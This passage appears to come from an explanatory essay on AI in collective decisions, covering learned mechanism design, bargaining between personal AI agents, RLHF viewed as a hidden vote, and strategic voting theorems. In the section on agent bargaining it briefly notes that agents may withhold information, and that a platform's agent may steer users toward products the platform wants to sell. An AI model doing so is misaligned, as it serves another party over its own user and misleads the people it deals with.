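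Nath and Sandholm used this approach to look for a rule that balances the budget with two people and three possible levels of value. The computer found a lottery whose worst-case loss was a seventh of the best fixed rule's, compared with half for choosing the ignored person at random. But the method scales badly, because with ten possible values each, three people can produce 1,000 combinations of reports and 20 people can produce 10²⁰.

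Neural networks can handle larger problems because they learn a general formula instead of a separate entry for each combination. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. RegretNet, from 2017, learns who should win an auction and what they should pay. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes regret, the amount a bidder could have gained by lying. RegretNet rediscovered the best auctions in cases economists had already solved, and earned more than any known design in some they hadn't. But training only makes regret small on the bids the network has seen, whereas Vickrey's proof covers every possible bid. Other networks have learned how to return more of the VCG surplus to the participants.

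The AI Economist (2020) learned tax rates in a simulated economy where artificial workers gathered materials and built houses. The goal was to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. It set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that results like this can arise when simulated people don't behave like real ones.

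### The "Democratic AI" experiment

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to design a rule that real people would vote for. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds. One player always got 10 coins, and the other three all got the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player could keep coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players.

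The researchers used three human-made rules for comparison. In the example below, the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poor players each contribute both of their 2 coins, so there are 17.6 coins to share.

| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
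| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards the poor players' effort, but the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. A rich player who notices this will contribute less, leaving less for everyone.

To train the network, the researchers first built virtual players that imitated the play in about 4,000 pilot games. A virtual player was more likely to vote for a rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins. Over 10,000 updates, the network adjusted its own rule to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. New human players then tried the AI's rule and one rival before voting between them. Each rule's chance of being used when the group played again equaled its share of the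 vote, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and disappeared when the poor players had only 2 coins each. Its 47.4% of the vote in that case was not reliably different from a tie.

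Training on human data made the network more popular with players. The researchers trained a second network on virtual players that only maximized their own winnings, and 57.2% of human players preferred the original. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the second network gave most of the fund to the poor players, the rich player stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. In another test, 61 former players practiced dividing the fund for about an hour, and 62.4% of new players preferred the AI's rule to the former players' divisions.

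Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win majority votes could neglect minorities, and they don't recommend letting AI make policy on its own. Players didn't know that an AI had designed one of the rules, so we can't infer from their votes whether people would accept such a rule if they knew.

### Later work

In the Koster experiment, the researchers chose the rival that the network trained against. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removed that choice by having players vote between two versions of the learned rule. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the process started from a random rule and, after about seven rounds of voting and retraining, produced one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

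More recent work uses language models. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes rules written as text, which a language model would revise after studying possible attacks and the losses they cause. Residents could at least read such a rule, unlike the weights of a neural network. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes an auction for writing text jointly. Each participant's model proposes probabilities for the next word and submits a bid, and the mechanism combines the proposals and sets payments. A town that wrote its statement on the bypass this way would again face the problem of rich and poor bidders.

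Designers can also test a rule with language models in place of people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that auction formats rank in the same order with AI bidders as with human ones. This should help designers choose among familiar formats, but it is less reassuring for a newly learned rule, which may have no human results for comparison.

### What a learned rule gives up

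Under the Clarke rule, lying provably never helps. Tacchetti and colleagues note that learned rules have no such guarantee, and that people who know their behavior will train the system may try to influence what it learns. For example, rich players could hold back their coins in the pilot games so that the network learns to pay them more to contribute.

Learned rules are also harder to explain. A resident billed $200 under the Clarke rule can check the amount with a calculator if they have the other reports. Koster and colleagues made their network easier to understand by giving it no memory of earlier rounds, which let them draw its whole policy as a simple chart. A more powerful network might win more votes but be impossible to summarize.

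A town could use the network as a source of ideas, with officials turning what it learned into a written rule, such as "share the fund according to the percentage of their coins each person gives, and pay nothing to anyone who gives less than half". Mathematicians or an AI system could then try to prove how people might exploit the rule. It would also need its own trial, because the players in the experiment voted for the network's version.

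## Bargaining between personal AI agents

Every payment rule in the previous section needs an operator to collect reports and send out bills. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected could often settle the matter between themselves. Suppose a delivery company would save $20 a night by driving past Cora's house, and the noise costs her $12. If she has the right to a quiet street, the company can pay her something between $12 and $20, and both of them gain. If the company has the right to drive there, she would pay at most $12 to stop it, which is less than the $20 it would lose. The truck takes the same route either way, and the right determines only whether Cora is compensated.

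This works only if the transaction costs of finding the other party, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal are less than the $8 the deal creates. A lawyer would charge that much for a minute or two of work, so towns usually make one rule for all trucks and residents instead.

### Krier's proposal

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could remove most of these costs. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would set a high price for diesel trucks on its street. A truck's agent would compare this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. If a neighbor in labor needed the fastest route to the hospital, everyone's agents would lower their prices to let her through.

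Krier would also let agents negotiate over new buildings. A developer would have to find a price that every nearby homeowner accepted. To stop one owner from holding out for an excessive payment, the owners would form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Owners who kept naming absurd prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claimed. A coalition that blocked a building would reimburse everyone else for losses such as higher rents.

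For questions about a community's values, the agents would switch to a mode that gives everyone an equal vote. The state would still define rights, enforce contracts and ban some purchases outright, such as permission to create a pandemic.

Obadia (2026) writes in a program thesis for ARIA, a British government research funder, that AI is already collapsing these transaction costs.

### Costs that agents can lower

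In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, but they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. An agent can request many quotes at once, draft terms and check for months whether the other side keeps to them. It could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead, because its time costs almost nothing.

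Agents also create new problems by making it easier to act. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers whose agents write a custom letter for every vacancy, leaving employers with more applications than they can screen. Sellers may respond to smarter buyers by making prices harder to compare. A shopping platform's own agent may steer users toward the products the platform wants to sell.

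Agents may also withhold information to get a better price. More computing power doesn't solve this, because a more capable agent may be better at hiding what its user would accept.

### Why two people can miss a good deal

Suppose Cora knows what the noise costs her and the company knows what the route would save, but neither knows the other's figure. Each figure is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the company's offer is higher than Cora's demand, the company pays her the midpoint of the two prices and the truck uses the route. Otherwise, the truck goes elsewhere.

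Honesty is a poor strategy here because if Cora asks for slightly more than her true cost, she gets more from every deal that still goes through and loses only deals that would have earned her almost nothing. When each side responds optimally to the other, Cora asks for two-thirds of her cost plus $25, and the company offers two-thirds of its saving plus $8.33. If the noise costs her $40 and the route saves the company $60, she asks for $51.67 and the company offers $48.33, so they miss a deal worth $20 in total.

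With these strategies, the truck passes only if the saving exceeds the cost by at least $25. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides together lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining rules would do better on average in this case. Their general theorem applies when each side's value is private and independent of the other's, could be anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

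- Efficiency: the two sides trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Honesty: reporting the truth is each side's best choice if the other side does the same.
- Voluntary participation: nobody expects to lose by taking part.
- No subsidy: no outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers AI agents because of a step in its proof called the revelation principle. For any form of haggling, with any number of rounds, a machine could ask both sides for their true figures, haggle for them exactly as they would have, and reach the same results. An AI delegate is close to being such a machine. Cora can be completely honest with her agent, which then asks for $51.67 on her behalf.

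A subsidy could save the lost deals, but in this example it would have to be at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much value as perfect bargaining would create on average.

The theorem has exceptions. If Cora's cost could only be $10 or $40, and the company's saving only $0 or $30, a fixed price of $20 would produce every worthwhile deal and no others. But this stops working if there is even a small chance of any figure in between.

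### Why large groups do worse

Suppose a new building would cost each of 100 homeowners between $0 and $1,000 in lost sunlight. Only the owners know their own losses, but the average is $500, so everyone expects a total of about $50,000. The developer can pay $70,000, so the building is almost certainly worthwhile, and there is enough money to compensate everyone.

If the developer offers each owner $700, each accepts with 70% probability. With ten owners and a budget of $7,000, all of them accept about 3% of the time. With 100 owners, they practically never all accept.

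Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree and their values are private and independent, then under mild conditions the chance that a group agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows, whatever bargaining rule it uses. This can happen even when everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

Owners inflate their claims because one claim among 100 rarely changes the decision. An owner who would lose $100 can claim nearly $1,000 with little risk of stopping the project. The developer can remove this temptation only by paying all 100 owners about the same amount, whatever they claim. Since the worst-affected owners won't agree for less than about $1,000, this would cost about $100,000. Owners would still inflate their claims even if faster agents collected them all within a second.

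Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, found a similar result when neighbors' losses are related, provided the rules treat everyone alike. As the group grows, either almost nothing changes or the bargaining becomes coercive. They cite American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that it would be efficient to run each field as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, up to 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully unified.

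Bargaining in large groups can fail even when the parties hide nothing from each other. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI, which leaves all the firms with fewer paying customers. Each firm would gain by automating more even if negotiation were free. The paper notes that Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

### Does the bargaining club make people honest?

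Krier's answer to inflated claims is that the club pays everyone the same clearing price, so "padding your number doesn't boost your check". To test this on a small club, suppose the building would cost Ana $200, Ben $400 and Cora $600. Nobody has to accept less than their minimum, so the common price is $600 each.

Krier is right about Ana. If she claims $500 instead of $200, the price stays at $600. But Cora's claim sets the price. If she is honest, she receives $600 for a loss of $600, so she risks nothing by asking for more. If she thinks the developer's limit per household is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, her best claim is $800. This cuts the chance of a deal from 40% to 20%, but she gains $200 if it goes through. Ben doesn't know the other claims and might set the price himself, so he has a reason to exaggerate too.

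The club could pay the median claim of $400 instead, but then Cora would lose $200 and the deal would no longer be voluntary. Under the Clarke rule from the previous section, all three would be honest. But if the developer could afford $3,000 in total, it would owe them $6,600.

Krier's fee on high claims discourages exaggeration. In this example, the fee would have to be 40% of Cora's claim to make her honest. She would pay that $240 whether or not the building went ahead, so she would be better off outside the club. The same fee would encourage Ana to claim less than her true loss, since a lower claim would reduce her fee without changing the price.

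The club can't charge the fee only to chronic exaggerators, because it doesn't have the information to distinguish them from people who really would lose a lot. Making objectors reimburse the rest of the town may be good policy, but owners then have to pay to say no.

### Possible replies and what they cost

One reply is that agents could prove what they say. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who must describe an idea to an investor to get funding, even though the investor could then take it. Their agents could discuss the idea inside tamper-proof hardware that releases the details only if they reach a deal. The paper finds that spending caps and minimum acceptable terms would preserve most of the benefit even if the agents made mistakes. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold only if the hardware and the program are secure. *Policy-Conditioned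 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a theoretical result that conditional disclosure can sustain efficient outcomes when people start with private information.

This is a good solution for inventions, and perhaps for the delivery company, which could show its fuel bills. It helps less with Cora. The hardware can prove that her agent passed on what she said, but not that she told it the truth about how much she minds the noise. She could let it share her sleep records and medical history as evidence, but she would lose some privacy. If most residents did this, anyone who refused would seem to be exaggerating.

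Prediction could also make the information less private. Lehrer and Neeman discuss earlier work showing that if people's information is even slightly correlated, a designer can use bets on other people's reports to give people a reason to be honest. They thought this was impractical in large groups because the designer would need to know what each person believes about particular others. An AI system that had interviewed everyone might come closer to knowing this, but its operator's estimates would again affect what people pay.

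The town could also make participation compulsory. As the previous section noted, this would allow efficient decisions with a balanced budget, but Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some people can expect to lose by taking part. A government already imposes such losses when it taxes residents or takes land for a road. Compulsion may be justified, but Krier proposed agents as an alternative to it.

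The most practical reply is to accept imperfect results, since losing 16% of the possible gains may be better than a blanket ban on trucks. A truck can also choose among many streets, so a street whose price is too high loses the fee to another. Krier's truck example is therefore more promising than the building example, although the residents of each street would still face the club's problem when setting their joint price.

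In the building example, the owners could give up unanimity. Suppose the developer offers each owner $700 and the project goes ahead if 60 of the 100 owners accept. Each owner's best choice is to vote honestly, and the project passes about 99% of the time, but about 30 owners would receive less than they lose. A town could hold this kind of vote, with fixed compensation, without any AI.

### Who starts with the rights and the money

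In Coase's argument, the truck takes the same route whoever holds the right, but this can fail when people are poor. Suppose the family with the asthmatic child would want at least $50 to let the truck pass, which would save the company $20, but could afford to pay only $5 to keep it away. The truck then makes a detour if the family holds the right, but drives past the child's home if the company does.

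Krier acknowledges this problem and adds that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. The essay therefore treats the starting rights as a constitutional choice, which should be based on existing law and changed through democratic politics. This is reasonable, but the town then has to make a collective decision before any bargaining starts. The starting rights matter for large groups too. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. If the factory held the right to pollute, those residents would have to raise money to stop it, and each would prefer that the others paid.

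Krier also suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford a capable agent. The vouchers would help people bargain well, but wouldn't give them more money to bargain with.

The equal-vote mode protects poor residents better, but somebody has to decide when it applies. Krier reserves it for community values such as neighborhood character, yet price settles the essay's main example of a dispute over neighborhood character, the new building. The choice of mode can determine the result. The bypass in the first section, for example, wins a vote but fails if its supporters have to compensate the losers.

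### What happens when agents bargain

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

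This shows that agents can handle the searching and haggling in a friendly market, but not how many good deals they missed. The volunteers also all worked for the company that made the agents.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which people had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, which are large differences given a median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the deals equally fair. Of 28 people who had a different model in each of two markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

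Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much control people should keep. In their experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded colored chips, which each player privately valued differently. Everyone played one game with an AI advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that acted for them. They could always ignore the AI and make their own moves.

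| AI available | Would choose it again | Change in share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The comparison groups, from an earlier experiment without AI, achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.033), and it was not significant after correcting for testing three kinds of AI (p = 0.10). The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". People changed 29% of the advisor's proposals, more often shrinking the trades than enlarging them, and most ignored the coach. But players had only 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI used about ten of them, which made it harder to use advice well.

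People who didn't use the delegate in games where it was available earned 21.6% more than people in the earlier experiment. Agents may help even those who don't use them, but the researchers warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because only the buyer had private information. The agents took about three rounds, where theory predicts 1.25. In the simulation they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to delay, though delay would matter much less in a real negotiation that took seconds.

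The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Software could catch such contracts by checking each side's profit before signing, but only if users had told it what the deal was worth to them. Agents can also pay for what they already have, as the vote buyers did in *Training AI to Govern for Us*.

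A stronger model doesn't always get its user a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu found that when models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model was the worst seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains. Instructions about how patient to be explained most of the differences in how agents split the gains. In Project Deal, however, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

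Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that some models got much better deals for consumers than others. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents negotiated contracts poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. A voucher that guaranteed everyone some agent would therefore not be enough. The town would have to test the agents against each other and publish the results, because residents with a worse agent probably wouldn't notice.

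## Training an AI model on many people's judgments as a hidden vote

The mediators, delegates and bargaining agents in the previous sections all run on language models. A delegate whose user tells it little relies on its model's default views. Those views come partly from raters, people whom AI companies ask to judge which of two answers is better. When raters disagree, training has to combine their judgments into one standard, which is a collective decision even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one.

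### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. The company fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* and predicts raters' choices from the gap between two scores, with the same formula as the Habermas Machine's reward model. Software adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.
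3. The company trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(t·r), where *t* sets how hard the training pushes.

The second step treats raters as interchangeable. This makes sense when a question has a right answer, because raters' mistakes tend to cancel, but less sense when raters want different things.

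### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if every pair of answers comes up equally often, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers in the order of their actual win rates.

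Suppose the five voters from the section on voting rules are rating a model's answers. Three rank them A>B>C and two rank them B>C>A.

| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% (two of the five) do. Training then magnifies B's small lead. If the language model began by giving the three answers equally often and *t* is 10, it ends up giving B about 95% of the time.

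Small changes in how the company collects the data would reverse this. If it showed A against B more than twice as often as it showed each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score. A would also come first if the company had all five raters judge every pair and kept only the majority's choice, which an engineer might think of as removing noise from the data. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice, and that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in pairwise majority votes.

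The Borda count's weakness to copies also matters more here than in an election, where someone has to nominate each copy. A language model that answers the same prompt many times will produce many paraphrases of a few answers, and the number of paraphrases of each answer depends largely on chance.

Borda is a reasonable rule for a chatbot because it favors answers that most people find acceptable, such as B, which is nobody's last choice. Critics reply that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

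### When the score contradicts everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against two conditions. Pareto optimality is Arrow's unanimity condition applied to scores. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking without cycles, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does so.

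The five-rater example already fails the second condition, since the majority ranking is A>B>C. The first condition is harder to violate, because the Borda count would respect unanimous preferences if every answer could have its own independent score. But a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from the answers' features. Ge and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of these features and prove that the standard fit can then fail both conditions.

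For example, suppose answers differ in detail and clarity. Most raters like both but care far more about clarity, while the rest dislike detail and are indifferent to clarity. The first answer has detail 2 and clarity 1, the second has 1 and 1, and the third has 0 and 0. The majority ranks them in that order, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Evenly spaced scores fit these choices best, and the detail values 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so the fitted model gives clarity no weight.

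Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the weights. The copy of the third answer is slightly clearer and less detailed than the original. Everyone prefers the copy, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less detailed, but the reward model scores it lower than the original.

Real reward models are large neural networks, but that does not by itself rule out this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. They also found that better data can help. If the comparisons evenly cover all the ways answers can differ, and the differences are of equal size, weighted sums respect unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though they can still contradict the majority.

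Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it chooses the answer with the most pairwise wins among those that a weighted sum can put there. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the rule never ranks the less preferred answer higher.

These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give some evidence from real ratings in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Their method produced about 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the standard fit on a dataset that recorded each rater's choices. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it does not change the result.

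### How much satisfaction the hidden vote can lose

A score can follow the majority and still serve people badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Each comparison counts as one choice, however much depends on it, so the majority's ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little reading but leaves a minority without information they need to afford college.

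*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. It divides the average utility people could get from the best possible model by the average utility they get from the model a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any population. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

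Gölz and colleagues let each person's utility *u* for an answer lie between 0 and 1, and assume that people choose less consistently when two answers are close. A person picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). If someone would pick the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

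(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for this β. Collecting more raters doesn't help.

Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. When people choose between the special answer and another, the minority almost always picks the special one, and the majority picks the other 61% of the time. These tendencies cancel out, so the choice splits about 50–50, as it does between any two of the other answers. The special answer has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't show which answer it is.

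| Method | Distortion with unrestricted training (β = 4.6) | Distortion when training must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit for some choices of pairs |
| Maximal lotteries | 2.34 | 2.34 |

RLHF does worst when raters mostly compare answers with one that the final model will hardly ever give. Suppose 96% of people value a full answer at 1, a short answer at 0.22 and a joke at 0, while 4% value the joke at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all comparisons are against the full answer, the joke gets a higher score than the short answer, because it wins 4.9% of its comparisons and the short answer wins 4.6%. If the starting model almost never gives the full answer and has to stay close to its earlier behavior, training will push it toward the joke. The joke gives an average utility of 0.04,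 compared with 0.21 for the short answer, which would win 70% of direct comparisons between the two.

This example depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model gives. A company can reduce the risk by having raters compare answers from the model it is about to train, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match.

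### Lotteries, groups and limits on harm

Nash learning from human feedback is the training method that corresponds to the maximal lotteries from the section on voting rules. It aims for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model that stays equally close to the starting point. With the five raters, the trained model would always give A. When preferences form a cycle, it mixes the answers. In an experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the trained model gave each of three colors about 33% of the time. The method has the best possible guarantee, but the two raters who prefer B never get that answer, and in a cycle the same user may get conflicting advice on different days.

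A chatbot, unlike a town choosing a road, can often give different people different answers. If half the users want one answer and half want another, a single policy for everyone satisfies half of them on average, but a model that knows what each user wants can satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives every group on a list the same guarantee that maximal lotteries give the whole population, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are well below the worst case of 2.34, but coffee is an easy test case. To use the method, the company must also choose the groups in advance and know which ones each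 user belongs to.

Giving people separate answers doesn't help when a decision affects everyone, as with kidney allocation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximize average welfare while keeping the harm to any person or group within a limit that somebody has to set, provided each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

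A company can also check where its raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, a standard reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. (Raters may also misreport their preferences to steer the result, which the section "How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions" covers.)

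### Principles written by the public

People can also write principles instead of judging answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers against a list of written principles, and training then continues much as before. The hidden vote remains. If each principle is treated as a voter, as Hollender and Kraiczy do, an answer can still score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

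In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public wrote a list of principles for training an AI model. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organizers merged similar statements, kept those with broad support across the two opinion groups that Polis identified, and trained a research model on the resulting list. About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own list. The model did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list for its Claude 3 models.

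The participants' votes therefore went through two rules, first Polis's and then the reward model's, with the organizers' editing in between.

Later exercises have been larger or more specific. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six online dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. In a separate project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what makes an AI system politically biased. They produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and more than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. The organization says its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models, but it doesn't name a specific change. For 2026, it planned to repeat the dialogues with the same people over time and publish a yearly index of public trust.

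In August 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for the models, and revised the document where it found their disagreements convincing. The public could propose changes, but OpenAI decided which ones to accept.

### Questions that counting should not settle

Bachmann and colleagues describe researchers who argue that alignment must go beyond adding up preferences, because people change their views through discussion and some disagreements are moral. Some questions also have answers that don't depend on what people prefer. In the 2025 dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. This is useful evidence about trust in politicians, but it doesn't show that the 58% are right. A majority of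 raters also shouldn't be able to train a chatbot to insult a minority.

The reply is that somebody decides these questions anyway. If a company's staff settle them, the company is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a few people now make most of the important choices in AI development, including which data to collect and whether to build a system for a given purpose. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide even how much weight each group should get.

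This reply is right that leaving a question to the company is also a choice of rule, but it doesn't follow that counting is better. A company may have good reasons to refuse help with weapons without polling anyone, and medical evidence is a better guide to a drug's safety than raters' opinions. The case for counting is stronger on matters of taste and balance, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or how much space it should give each side of a political dispute. A company could publish which questions it settles by counting, how it chose the pairs of answers, and how it combined the raters' choices. Outsiders would need the last two facts to work out why a model trained on the five raters' judgments answers B.

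## How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions

Two of the five raters in the previous section could change the model's answer by lying. Three raters rank the answers A>B>C and two rank them B>C>A. The model answers B because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. If two of the raters who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's rate would fall to 50% and the model would answer A.

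People can also take part under several identities, plant text that misleads an AI system, or run the system themselves and set it up to give the result they want. AI makes all of this easier, but some defenses work much better than others.

### Why every voting rule rewards some lies

In a Borda election with the same five rankings, B beats A by 7 points to 6 if everyone votes honestly. If one A-supporter moves B to last place, B drops to 6 points, and A wins if ties go to A.

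The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that no better rule can remove this problem completely. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from the ballots without using chance, and each of three or more alternatives can win. Then either one voter is a dictator whose favorite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

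The theorem follows from Arrow's. Suppose no voter can gain by lying, and one voter's new ballot changes the winner from x to y. The old ballot must have ranked x above y, because otherwise a voter who truly held that ranking would have gained by submitting the new ballot. By the same reasoning, the new ballot must rank y above x. So the winner can change from x to y only if some voter raises y above x.

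This lets us build a collective ranking. To compare two alternatives, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. One of the two must win, and the result depends only on how voters rank that pair, as Arrow's independence condition requires. The comparisons also respect unanimity and never form a cycle. By Arrow's theorem the ranking has a dictator, and the original rule always elects that person's favorite.

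The theorem has useful exceptions. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two alternatives, or when a machine draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The same is true when opinions fit on one line and the group picks the median. Suppose three residents want to spend $2 million, $5 million and $8 million on noise barriers. If the town takes the average, the third resident can raise it from $5 million to $8 million by asking for $17 million. With the median, asking for more than $8 million would leave the result at $5 million.

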